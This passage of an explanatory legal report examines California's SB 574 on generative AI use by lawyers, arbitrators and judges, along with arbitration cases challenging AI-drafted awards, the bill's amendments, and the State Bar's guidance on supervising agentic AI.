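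JAMS, a competing provider, has been more cautious. As of February 2026, it offered AI transcription and had issued guidelines for cases about AI systems, but it had no comparable tool for drafting awards.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

Parties who use the AI Arbitrator know that software will draft their award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, by contrast, a party claimed that the arbitrator had used AI without telling anyone.

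John LaPaglia bought computer games through Steam, an online store owned by Valve Corporation. In October 2023 he began an arbitration with the AAA, alleging that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had caused him to overpay by an estimated $3,266.72. The arbitrator heard his case with those of 22 other customers over 10 days in La Jolla, California, and ruled for Valve on January 7, 2025. In April LaPaglia asked the federal court in San Diego to vacate the award. He objected to the joint hearing, the exclusion of an expert report on Valve's market share, and the arbitrator's alleged use of AI.

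LaPaglia's lawyer, Xinlin Li Morrow (2025), relied on circumstantial evidence in the *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*. During a break in the hearing, the arbitrator had reportedly said he once used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. He had also said he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The case had a 2,000-page transcript, and he issued his 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year.

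The award also contained uncited factual statements that, according to Morrow, had no basis in the record. One was about horror elements in the game platform Roblox, another about a cloud gaming partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and a third about competition from China. Finally, a law clerk had entered the paragraph on Roblox into ChatGPT and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. According to ChatGPT's response, the awkward phrasing, redundancy and incoherence suggested AI.

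The last item is very weak evidence. ChatGPT has no record of what it wrote for other users, and many people write awkward, repetitive paragraphs without help. A person can also write 29 pages in 15 days. The unsupported facts are the best evidence, because language models produce plausible details that nobody gave them. But the arbitrator could have remembered those facts or found them online, which would be a different fault.

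Morrow argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers, which is a ground for vacating an award under § 10(a)(4) of the FAA. LaPaglia's contract with Valve promised "a neutral arbitrator", a written decision and a statement of reasons, and Morrow argued that the parties had expected all of this from a human. There was no precedent about AI, so Morrow cited cases about people. In one, a federal appeals court vacated an award because one panel member was an impostor who lacked the required qualifications. In an 1853 Virginia case, arbitrators had appointed other people to examine the accounts in a dispute and adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers themselves. The court held that this was enough to set the award aside. The Virginia case is the closer analogy to an arbitrator who signs an AI's draft without checking it.

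No court has ruled on that argument. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on December 9 for lack of jurisdiction. The FAA does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear a challenge to an award. The challenge must either raise a question of federal law or involve more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters*, a court deciding this looks only at the petition and ignores the dispute behind it, so LaPaglia's federal antitrust claims did not count. The award he challenged was for zero dollars, and he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. He argued that his attorney's fees would take the total past $75,000, but he had not estimated them, and the court held that it could not consider them anyway.

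Valve had meanwhile gone to a Washington state court, which confirmed the award on June 30, 2025, according to Valve. While the case was pending, *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, a commentary from the Silicon Valley arbitration center SVAMC, had noted that no US court had decided whether AI authorship alone justifies vacating an award under the FAA. The dismissal left that question open and showed why state law matters, since few consumers will have an award large enough to challenge in federal court.

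### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

Four months later, on April 22, 2026, the Québec Superior Court did decide such a case, with much stronger evidence. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), it annulled an award because it concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no national court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before.

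The dispute concerned a residence for adults in Montreal that claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority for places it had kept available. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The residence's association, ARIHQ, gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay. The parties chose an arbitrator from ten names listed in the agreement. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

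To support that conclusion, the arbitrator cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award did not exist. The arbitrator himself relied on no other authorities, and the rest of those cited in his own award appeared where he summarized the parties' arguments.

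The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not find that the arbitrator had used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed. In a civil case the applicants only had to show that AI use was more likely than not, and they had proved that the authorities were fictitious. From this he inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. The inference is reasonable, since a person rarely invents five authorities by mistake, but no admission, chat log or analysis of writing style confirmed it.

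The authority also argued that using AI is not among the grounds for annulment in Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure. The judge agreed, but the code allows annulment when an arbitration has not followed the applicable procedure, and he held that this procedure includes how the arbitrator deliberates and writes the decision. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide their case. Writing reasons is part of deciding well, because people often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, and entering details of a case into an AI tool can breach that duty.

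The judge accepted that an arbitrator may use researchers, clerks, translation aids and notes prepared by the lawyers, provided that the arbitrator remains responsible for writing the decision. He also saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the issue was not whether AI use was itself a ground for setting the award aside.

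Before annulling an award for a breach of procedure, a Quebec court weighs how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the result. In this case, the invented authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and the judge thought the arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had checked them. The judge concluded that the breach had probably had an important effect on the result, annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

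That conclusion about the result is the most debatable part of the judgment. The applicants had also argued that the 90-day limit was illegal, but the judge rejected this, partly because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a real case. A careful arbitrator could therefore have reached the same decision using real authorities. But another arbitrator had decided the same question differently, so the outcome was not certain. The judge did not need to find that the award was wrong, and Quebec law would not have let him annul it for a legal error alone.

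The judge said that awards with some incorrect references, or with minimal use of AI, might survive. His reasoning also depends heavily on what the parties had agreed to, so it would apply less strongly to the AAA's process, in which both sides accept an AI's preliminary decision in advance. And it helps only a party who can prove delegation, which in this case the fake citations did. An arbitrator who let an AI write the whole award would leave far less evidence if the citations were real.

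## January to September 2026: how the bill was amended and passed

The California Senate passed SB 574 in January 2026, voting to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. The bill was still waiting for the Assembly to take it up in April, when the Québec court annulled the ARIHQ award. In August the Assembly sent back a quite different version, which required lawyers to tell courts when they had used AI and dropped most of the Senate's limits on arbitrators. By then much of the opposition concerned the confidentiality of mediation, which has little to do with AI.

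Senator Umberg introduced SB 574 in February 2025 as a nonsubstantive change to a law on University of California contracts, according to the tracked versions on CalMatters' page for the bill. In March 2025 he turned it into a proposal to speed up the approval of single-family houses of 1,600 square feet or less. On January 5, 2026, he replaced the housing text with the AI rules. California legislators often reuse stalled bills this way. A bill from the first year of a two-year session must leave its first house by January 31 of the second year, so Umberg had less than four weeks to get it through the Senate.

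The Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Senator Tom Umberg, who introduced the bill, approved it 13–0 on January 13. The Appropriations Committee approved it 7–0 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it 39–0 on January 29, on a consent calendar for uncontroversial bills. The Judiciary Committee knew of one supporter, the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, and no opponents. Its staff saw no conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act.

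### Four rounds of changes in the Assembly

Umberg's amendments of June 22 added a requirement that judges disclose any reliance on generative AI in their decisions. They also made the State Bar, or an organization it approved, responsible for handling complaints about the arbitrators and mediators it certified. Finally, they added a definition of the "public" AI systems into which lawyers could not enter confidential information: systems that let unauthorized people see the data or used it for training without the lawyer's permission.

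The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved that version 12–0 on June 30, according to the official history. The Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026) gave the vote as 7–0, perhaps because some members had not yet voted when the reporter wrote the story. The committee had agreed on several changes with Umberg, but because of legislative deadlines, the next committee, Privacy and Consumer Protection, had to adopt them. It adopted them 15–0 on July 1, along with changes of its own.

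The resulting July 2 version was the most important for lawyers. It was the first to forbid them to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and to require them to tell a court that they had used it. It also removed the judges' duty to disclose.

The Appropriations Committee's amendments of August 13 were mostly deletions. The committee approved the bill 11–0, with four members not voting. On August 21 the Assembly made one last change, to the complaint process, and voted 55–17 to suspend one of its procedural rules. No other vote in the bill's official history had any votes against.

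On August 31, the last day of the session, the Assembly passed the bill 75–0 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 39–0. The governor received it on September 9. Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* counts six amendments, two in the Senate (including the housing text) and four in the Assembly. The table shows the main provisions from the first AI version onward.

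| Subject | What changed, and when | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers delegating the practice of law | July 2: ban added | Banned |
| Confidential information | January 5: lawyers may not enter it into a "public" system. June 22: "public" defined. July 2: definition replaced by a test of who has access. August 13: the word "public" dropped | Ban covers any generative AI system that fails the access test |
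| Lawyers' duties on bias | January 5: no unlawful discrimination through AI; reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content. August 13: both dropped | None |
| Lawyers' disclosure | January 5: consider disclosing AI use in content for the public. July 2: disclosure to courts made mandatory | Mandatory for documents submitted to a court; lawyers need only consider it for public content |
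| Citations in court papers | January 5: "the attorney" responsible must have "personally read and verified" them. August 13: "read and" dropped, "the" changed to "an" | "An attorney" responsible must have "personally verified" them |
| Judges' disclosure | June 22: mandatory disclosure added. July 2: replaced by a review | Judicial Council must revisit Standard 10.80 |
| Arbitrators | January 5: six provisions. August 13: four dropped | No delegation; no undisclosed reliance on AI information outside the record |
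| Complaints about certified neutrals | June 22: new process added. August 13 and 21: access to records narrowed | State Bar or approved organization handles complaints |

The four provisions on arbitrators that were removed from the bill on August 13 overlapped in places. Arbitrators would not have been allowed to let AI replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. They could not hand over their powers to AI, and had to avoid giving it any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision. If a tool could not cite sources that someone could check, they could not assume that such sources existed. They also had to take responsibility for the whole award, however much they had used AI.

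The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said in July that the list used "various synonyms for 'delegate'" and mostly restated one basic principle. That is a fair description of most of the list, but the clause on tasks went further. An arbitrator who has AI summarize a long transcript has arguably not delegated a decision, but the summary could easily influence one.

Two changes that the Judiciary Committee announced never appeared in the bill as described. One would have required the Judicial Council to review its standard every two years. The other would have required the filing lawyer to certify that they, or an attorney they supervised, had read every case cited. The July 2 text kept the stricter rule that the responsible attorney must have personally read each citation. Six weeks later, the Appropriations Committee removed the reading requirement.

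The official summaries still described the bill as it stood before these edits. The Senate's analysis for the final vote stated that lawyers must have "personally read and verified" their citations and that arbitrators could not delegate tasks that might influence a decision. The Assembly's last floor analysis also described a duty to read the cited cases. Courts sometimes consult such documents when a statute is unclear, so a party could cite them to argue that verifying a case still means reading it. The deletion seems to be better evidence of the Legislature's intent, since the analyses described words no longer in the bill.

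### The case for the bill

According to the Daily Journal, Umberg told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that AI is "a helpful tool, but it's not infallible", so a human has to be responsible for whatever it helps to produce. Mayer Brown quotes him as saying that the ultimate decisions in arbitration should be "made by people, not algorithms".

"Ultimate decisions" is less precise than the bill, which bars arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making. An arbitrator who signs an award that AI drafted has arguably made the ultimate decision, but may still have delegated part of the process.

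Assembly staff cited recent examples of the problem. In April 2026, the State Bar brought disciplinary charges against two lawyers over false AI-generated content in court filings, and a third agreed to a license suspension. In June, a federal judge in Mississippi canceled a civil trial and fined lawyers on both sides for filing fake citations. The staff noted that such cases continued despite existing State Bar and Judicial Council rules on AI, and reported Umberg's view that the profession therefore needed a statute.

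The examples only partly support that argument. Lawyers were still filing false citations, but the State Bar and a court were already punishing lawyers under existing law. A lawyer who ignores a rule of professional conduct may ignore a statute too. The stronger argument is that a statute gets more attention than committee guidance and settles whether a duty is binding, and that some of SB 574's duties, such as disclosure to courts, were new.

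Benesch reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, focused on court filings when she presented the bill on the Assembly floor. She told members that "some of the most egregious hallucinations" had appeared in legal briefs.

Oakland Privacy was more concerned with the people whose details end up in legal files. It called the bill's rules "modest baseline standards" and singled out the list of protected information, which runs from Social Security numbers to medical and financial records. It liked the last item, which covers anything that a court order, rule or statute makes confidential, because it would let the law adapt as other rules change. It also argued that a person's consent to a lawyer putting their data into a public chatbot should not matter much, because people involved in a lawsuit are under some pressure.

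That argument is strongest for witnesses and opposing parties, because they did not choose the lawyer who holds their information. It is weaker for a client who understands the risk and wants a cheaper service.

By the end of June, the bill also had the support of SEIU California, the state council of a large service workers' union, and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on the technology industry's economic effects. The committees quoted only Oakland Privacy's reasons. The Assembly Judiciary Committee described the three organizations as wanting to prevent the worst harms from AI.

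### What the American Arbitration Association asked for

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), whose AI Arbitrator the committees repeatedly cited, was the first organization to oppose the bill. The committees recorded its position as opposed unless amended. The AAA sent its proposed changes to the AI provisions on June 25, three days after Umberg's first Assembly amendments, and sent a letter about mediation the next day.

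The Assembly Judiciary Committee summarized the AAA's AI objections in two points. The AAA thought the arbitration provisions needed clarity, and it wanted protection from liability if an arbitrator used AI. The committees quoted milder passages, in which the AAA pointed to its own AI standards and guidance for arbitrators and accepted that several elements of those standards matched the bill's aims. It also warned that well-meant safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation" or slow the responsible use of tools that help the parties.

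The August 13 amendments gave the AAA some of the clarity it wanted. They cut the arbitrators' section to two prohibitions and added a sentence preserving the duties of neutrality, competence and diligence. The AAA probably benefited most from the removal of the clause on tasks that could influence a decision, since it would be hard to argue that the AI Arbitrator's summaries and draft awards could not influence the outcome. But the bill still banned delegating "any part" of the decision-making process and did not define delegation. The AAA may not have prompted the cuts, since the privacy committee had already noticed the repetition.

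The August amendments removed the sentence that made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award. A losing party might have tried to use that sentence against an arbitrator, but nothing in the enacted text limits an arbitrator's liability for using AI.

On mediation, the AAA asked the Legislature to delete the provision that gave the State Bar access to confidential records. The Legislature kept the provision but narrowed it. The Senate's staff still listed the AAA as an opponent on August 27, after the final amendments. Four other organizations had joined it:

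- the California Dispute Resolution Council;
- the alternative dispute resolution committee of the California Lawyers Association's Litigation Section;
- Collaborative Practice California;
- the Family Law Section of the Los Angeles County Bar Association.

None of the four appeared in the Appropriations Committee's analysis of August 5, so they seem to have registered their opposition in August, at the height of the dispute over mediation. Confidentiality was probably their main concern too, because family lawyers and collaborative practitioners settle many cases privately.

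### Judges: from a duty to disclose to a review

For ten days in the summer of 2026, SB 574 included a requirement that judges disclose the use of generative AI in their decisions. The June 22 text covered every kind of ruling in civil and criminal cases. A judge would have had to disclose whether anyone involved in researching or drafting the decision, including a law clerk, had relied on AI. This went much further than the rules the Judicial Council adopted in 2025, although the Daily Journal called them similar, because Standard 10.80 only asks judges to consider disclosure.

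The July 2 amendments replaced judges' duty to disclose their use of AI to the parties with § 180, which orders the Judicial Council to revisit the standard. They also required lawyers to disclose their use of AI to judges.

The committees did not explain the switch, and no court or judges' organization is listed among the bill's opponents. The Legislature may have preferred to let the judicial branch decide how its judges work, especially since the council had adopted its standard only the year before.

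Lawyers and judges could also be treated differently because when lawyers disclose AI use, the court knows a brief may need closer checking, while judges already give their reasoning in rulings that the losing side can appeal. But a party reading a ruling cannot tell whether the judge overlooked a document because an AI summary left it out.

The Los Angeles Superior Court was piloting an AI clerk made by a company called Learned Hand. According to the Assembly privacy committee, at least nine other states had similar pilots. The committee cited a May article in which CalMatters warned readers in the headline that they would not know if the tool was looking at their case.

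The June 22 text would have required judges to disclose when they relied on generative AI. As enacted, SB 574 lets judges decide whether to disclose, at least until the Judicial Council acts. The council could satisfy § 180 by reviewing the standard in public and deciding that it needed no change. Because the law lacks the two-year cycle that the Judiciary Committee announced, one review would be enough, and the council could choose when to hold it. A stronger standard would remain advisory unless the council made it a rule of court.

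### Complaints about neutrals and the confidentiality of mediation

The amendments to § 6173 grew out of SB 940, a 2024 law, also by Umberg, that created the State Bar's voluntary certification program. Certified arbitrators must follow the Judicial Council's ethics standards for neutral arbitrators, and certified mediators must follow standards equivalent to those for court-connected mediation. The program's tiers reflect a provider's commitment to accountability and consumer protection, not its quality. *New Regulation of California ADR?*, which draws on an interview with Umberg, describes his hope that market forces would push providers to comply, presumably because clients would come to prefer certified neutrals.

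SB 940 left complaints to the providers themselves, so the organization that earned fees from a mediator would also have judged complaints about that mediator. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that the program "lacked any meaningful enforcement mechanism". SB 574 moved complaints to an outside body. To avoid bias, the July 2 amendments prohibited the State Bar from approving a voluntary association of attorneys for the work.

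California law generally keeps what people say in a mediation out of later proceedings, so that they can make offers and admit weaknesses without fear that the other side will use them in court. The same rule covers most of the evidence an outside investigator would need, so it can also protect a mediator who lies or takes sides. State Bar executive director Laura Enderton-Speed told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that her agency had no official position on SB 574 but had asked for a limited exception to mediation confidentiality, so that members of the public could report ethical violations.

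Legislators had been through this argument in 2023, when another lawmaker proposed AB 924, which would have put private dispute resolution under the State Bar's oversight. Daily Journal's *Proposed law would gut mediation confidentiality, many groups say* (2023) traced the idea to the scandal over Tom Girardi, a Los Angeles lawyer who stole millions from his clients. The bill's author believed the private dispute resolution industry had played a part in the scandal. An unusually broad coalition objected that the bill threatened litigants' privacy. A month later the author quietly dropped it, as Daily Journal's *After pushback, bill to pare mediation confidentiality stalls* (2023) reported.

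The June 22 version of SB 574 was about as broad as AB 924. It would have required certified neutrals and any lawyers involved to give the State Bar "all requested information, records, or communications", despite mediation confidentiality, lawyer-client privilege and the protection for lawyers' working papers. The AAA predicted that mediators would therefore stay out of the certification program, which is voluntary. The Legislature then narrowed the provision in two steps.

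The August 13 amendments limited requests to material relevant to the conduct alleged in the complaint. They restored lawyer-client privilege and the protection for working papers, unless everyone who holds the protection consents in writing. Filing a complaint counts as consent for material that only the complainant has the right to protect. The State Bar may use the material it receives only for the complaint and may show it only to those directly concerned.

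The August 21 amendment then limited the duty to mediations in which one party has no lawyer. The analyses do not explain the reason for this limit. A likely reason is that people without lawyers are the easiest to mislead and have nobody with them to notice when it happens.

Mediator Jeff Kichaven opposed even a careful version of the process. California does not discipline doctors or accountants for a single act of ordinary negligence but looks for repeated failures, and Kichaven (2026) argued in *Mediator certification deserves to flatline* that a fair process for mediators would have to do the same. The State Bar would then need to reopen earlier mediations that had led to complaints, the accused mediator would need an equal right to use them, and the evidence would have to remain available indefinitely. A stranger's complaint about a mediator could lead investigators to question people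 who had settled a harassment or fraud case with that mediator years before and had never complained about anyone.

Kichaven published this the day after the August 13 amendments but appears to describe the earlier text. The new limit on how the State Bar may use records seems to rule out the permanent pool of evidence he feared. But if he is right that fairness requires proof of a pattern, that limit may also prevent the State Bar from proving one. The August 21 amendment deals with many of his examples more directly, since the parties to a large harassment or fraud settlement usually have lawyers.

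Kichaven also argued that nobody had shown a need for certification, partly because there had been no wave of malpractice claims against mediators. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because someone who cannot use what a mediator said as evidence has little reason to sue, however badly the mediator behaved.

The narrowing may have unintentionally exempted arbitrators from the duty to produce records. Assembly staff wrote that the complaint process was a response to arbitration providers' development of AI tools, and that it would cover all arbitrators, "human and computer". But the August 21 clause provides that the whole subparagraph on producing records "shall only apply to a mediation where one of the parties is self-represented". Under a literal reading, a certified arbitrator accused of letting AI write an award has no duty under § 6173 to hand over records. The Legislature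 may have meant only to limit which mediations the duty covers and to leave arbitrations as they were. The Assembly's last floor analysis suggests this, since it describes the change as a clarification of "the mediation provisions".

The State Bar's complaint process covers breaches of the applicable ethical standards, but the ban on delegation is in a different statute. A person complaining about an arbitrator's use of AI would therefore have to show that it also broke one of those standards. The process does not cover neutrals who never sought certification.

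The State Bar's certification program for neutrals was still being developed while the Legislature debated it. Mediation Magazine's *Mediation Aspects of SB940 in California* reported that the State Bar's working group planned to discuss the proposed SB 574 language at its meetings in August and probably September. The group had also proposed allowing the State Bar to consider a less contentious source of evidence, complaint-related information from a court, when deciding on a neutral's certification. According to the State Bar of California's *ADR WG Report and Recommendations with Attachments*, the program aims to promote adherence to ethical standards.

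### What the bill would cost

Neither house could estimate the bill's total cost. In January the Senate Appropriations Committee warned of extra work for the courts, such as motions against lawyers over prohibited AI use and disputes about sanctions. It estimated that an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 in staff time, so ten additional days would cost about $105,000. It also expected costs for public agencies that employ lawyers, including the state Department of Justice.

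By August the bill had added new duties, including a complaint process that the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated would probably cost the State Bar more than $150,000 a year. The committee based that figure on the State Bar's estimate that the certification program would need one or two full-time employees and a part-time supervisor. But that staffing is for the whole program, most of which SB 940 already required, so SB 574 accounts for only part of the cost. The State Bar said it could cover the costs with fees from applicants, and the law forbids it to use lawyers' annual license fees. It could not predict how many complaints it would receive because it did not know how many neutrals would apply.

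The committee did not estimate the cost of the Judicial Council's review of Standard 10.80. It thought the cost to the courts could be significant, partly because they would have to process many AI disclosures. Its staff noted that the bill's definition of generative AI probably covers the AI features of ordinary legal research services. If most lawyers use those features, most filings could need a disclosure. The committee's warning is reasonable, but without an estimate of the number of disclosures, it is little guide to the likely cost.

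### Whether California was first

Law firms describe SB 574's novelty slightly differently. Mayer Brown calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at generative AI use by lawyers and arbitrators. Benesch refers only to lawyers, calling California the first state to regulate their use of generative AI by statute. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* is more cautious, calling California "one of the first states" to do so expressly.

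Other states had already passed related laws. Louisiana's 2025 act on AI-made evidence requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it in court. A lawyer could break that law without using AI, for example by failing to check a faked recording supplied by a client. SB 574 instead governs how lawyers use AI in their own work, including advice and contracts that no court will see. Individual judges had also been ordering lawyers to disclose AI use or check its output since 2023, but those orders bind only the people who appear before those judges.

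Mayer Brown's claim is correct if "aimed specifically" is read strictly, but it would be wrong to say more broadly that California was the first state to legislate on lawyers and AI. The claim is strongest for arbitrators. In February 2026, when the bill had passed only the Senate, Bloomberg Government reported that California could become the first state to prohibit arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

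## From January 2027: what lawyers may not delegate or enter into an AI system

The main section for lawyers, § 6068.1, opens by preserving the duties of reasonable competence and diligence. A lawyer who follows the rest of the section can therefore still face discipline for bad work. If an AI tool drafts a contract that contains no false statement to correct but leaves out a standard protection, the lawyer who sends it to the client may have been incompetent.

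### Delegating the practice of law

The next sentence provides that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Lawyers need only take reasonable steps to check AI output, but the ban on delegation has no such qualification and no exception for client consent. SB 574 doesn't define "delegate" or "the practice of law". WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) and a law firm's note on Mondaq (2026) conclude that this leaves the line between assistance and delegation unresolved.

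Read literally, the ban could cover a great deal of work. California courts have long treated giving legal advice and preparing contracts as the practice of law, even outside litigation. Lawyers also use "delegate" for work they supervise, as when a partner delegates a first draft to an associate and then corrects it. If both terms have those meanings in the ban, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the first draft of a lease breaks the law, no matter how carefully the lawyer revises the draft.

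The rest of the section makes that reading hard to defend. It lists duties for a lawyer who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", including a duty to correct errors in "any material used by the attorney". Those duties would make little sense if lawyers could not use AI drafts at all. The ban for arbitrators also covers "any part" of their decision-making, words that the ban for lawyers does not include.

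Law firms have mostly adopted the narrower reading. According to Mondaq, AI can help with research, drafting, discovery review and correspondence as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. Mondaq's *California Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Legislation Governing Lawyer AI Use* (2026) calls the ban a hard line but interprets it the same way. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) expects the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. Fraser (2026) was more worried in *California SB 574*, written while the bill was pending, and asked whether AI's home state would "kill off" AI for law, but thought much of the bill made sense. Law firms have an interest in a narrow reading because a broad one would restrict their own work.

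The narrow reading also has a weakness, because a lawyer can be responsible for a judgment without having made it. The State Bar can discipline a lawyer who signs whatever the software produces, even though that lawyer has not judged anything. The ban adds little to existing law unless it requires the lawyer to do some of the thinking.

Wayne Stacy, of Berkeley's law and technology center, has described most of SB 574 as "duplicative" because lawyers' ethics rules already imposed similar duties. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law*, which quotes Stacy, argues in response that court rules and ethics opinions lack the uniformity and enforceability of a statute. That is a good argument about disclosure to courts, where requirements have varied from judge to judge, but it is less convincing about delegation, because California's rule on competence already applies statewide and the State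 Bar enforces it. Since 2023 the State Bar had also advised lawyers not to delegate their professional judgment to AI. The ban's main effect is probably to make that advice binding.

### The State Bar's 2026 guidance

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where the limits on lawyers' use of AI might fall. The State Bar's Board of Trustees approved it on May 14, 2026, replacing the 2023 version, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*. The update was partly a response to an August 22, 2025, letter in which the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the State Bar to consider further guidance on "agentic AI", meaning automated programs that can plan and carry out tasks.

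Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agentic system do any of the following without "meaningful lawyer supervision" and review:

- make substantive legal determinations;
- communicate legal advice;
- prepare and file pleadings;
- otherwise act in a representative capacity.

The State Bar's committee was stricter about courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let AI file documents or communicate with the court on its own. Systems with more autonomy need more oversight. Lawyers must also understand when a system can act without a prompt and which data it can access, and reassess it periodically because updates can change its behavior.

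The guidance is only advisory, and it doesn't interpret SB 574, because the Board approved it seven weeks before the ban on delegation first appeared in the bill. It also allows software to make even substantive legal determinations under meaningful supervision, while the statute has no exception for supervised delegation. WilmerHale nevertheless treats the guidance as the more concrete limit, and the State Bar Court may well do the same, since SB 574 contains nothing more specific.

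The guidance does not define "meaningful" either, but some cases are clear. A lawyer who has AI draft a confidentiality agreement and then reads and revises all of it complies under almost any interpretation. A firm whose chatbot answers clients' legal questions without a lawyer seeing the answers is letting software communicate legal advice, which the guidance forbids and the statute very likely forbids too.

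Large document reviews are harder. Suppose a client wants to buy a company, AI reads the company's 10,000 contracts and flags 300, and the lawyers read only those 300. No lawyer has made a judgment about the other 9,700, but reading them all would remove the reason for using the software. The lawyers could instead read a random sample. If they read 300 of the unflagged contracts and found no missed problems, they could be about 95% confident that the software had missed problems in fewer than 1% of the 9,700, or about 97 contracts. Deciding whether that risk is acceptable for this purchase would be a legal judgment about the method, and arguably enough to avoid delegation. An older program that sorts documents but cannot generate text would fall outside the ban because it isn't generative AI.

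The guidance also covers billing and communication with clients, which § 6068.1 does not address. Lawyers may charge for time spent writing prompts and checking output. Subscriptions to general AI tools typically count as overhead. A lawyer may pass on the cost of a tool used for one client's matter if the fee agreement discloses it, but may not add a markup without the client's informed written consent. Lawyers must also consider telling clients how they intend to use AI. SB 574 does not require them to tell clients, though it does require them to tell the court.

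### Firms built around automated work

Some law firms, often called "AI-native", are built around highly automated workflows. Mondaq concludes that SB 574 does not rule out this model but makes real review by a lawyer at the points where the substance is decided more important than "rubber-stamp supervision".

These firms save money by spending less lawyer time on each matter. A lawyer who approves 100 demand letters in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each. That may be enough for a routine letter about an unpaid invoice, but probably not for one that gives up a legal claim. SB 574 sets no minimum review time, so a firm has to decide which choices need a lawyer. A record of the drafts its lawyers changed or rejected would also help, because an investigator may suspect that lawyers who approve every draft unchanged do not read them.

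Under the guidance, the lawyers who manage such a firm should set policies on AI and train their staff. A junior lawyer remains responsible even when following a supervisor's instructions, and must judge independently whether a use of AI is proper.

The ban applies only to attorneys. It doesn't cover a technology company that employs no lawyers and sells AI-written legal documents to the public, although California's law on unauthorized practice may. An AI-native law firm could therefore face a limit that some of its competitors don't.

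### What lawyers may not enter

The confidentiality duty in § 6068.1(a)(3)(A) covers "confidential, personal identifying, and other nonpublic information". A lawyer may enter such information into a generative AI system only if access to it is restricted to the lawyer and to people whom the lawyer has authorized and who are obligated to protect its confidentiality.

An engineer at the AI company who can open the lawyer's chats without authorization fails the first condition. A consultant whom the lawyer invites into a shared workspace without a confidentiality agreement fails the second. A lawyer can violate the rule just by entering the information, even if nobody ever looks at it.

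Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, personal identifying information includes:

- driver's license, Social Security and account numbers, and identification numbers from criminal records systems;
- dates of birth;
- addresses and phone numbers of parties, victims, witnesses and court personnel;
- medical, psychiatric and financial information;
- anything else that a court has sealed or that a court rule or statute makes confidential.

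Names are not on the list. But the word "includes" leaves it open, and a client's name may be confidential anyway.

Some of these details are often public. Under § 128.7, court papers must show the signer's address and any telephone number, so a motion by a self-represented opponent contains a party's contact details. The more sensible reading is that the list covers only nonpublic details, because the phrase "other nonpublic information" implies that the confidential and personal information mentioned before it is nonpublic too. But the list has no exception for public records, which suggests that a lawyer could not upload that motion to an ordinary chatbot. A cautious lawyer can delete the address first.

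The word "enter" clearly covers typing and uploading. It fits less well when a lawyer connects an AI agent to the firm's email or files and the agent finds the information itself. A court would probably treat making the connection as entering the information, because otherwise the rule would not cover the riskier arrangement. The State Bar of California says lawyers must limit what an agent can access and must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

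The guidance lets a lawyer use a tool with material risks to confidentiality if the client gives informed consent. Section 6068.1 has no such exception, so a lawyer with the client's written consent could still break the statute by using a chatbot that fails the access test. The lawyer might argue that the information was no longer confidential once the client agreed to share it, but that argument would not work for medical records or a witness's phone number.

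### Whether the rule still covers training

The enacted text mentions only access, but the dropped definition of a "public" system also expressly covered training "without authorization from the attorney", according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Training can still fail the access test if it exposes the information to other people. The State Bar's committee warns that a tool may learn from what a lawyer enters and use it in a response to someone else. That person has neither the lawyer's authorization nor a duty of confidentiality. By contrast, a firm that trains a private model for its own lawyers gives no outsider access, so the training should be lawful. The case is harder when a company removes identifying details before training a shared model. The lawyer would need to know how well the removal works, and details that seem harmless on their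 own can identify a client when combined.

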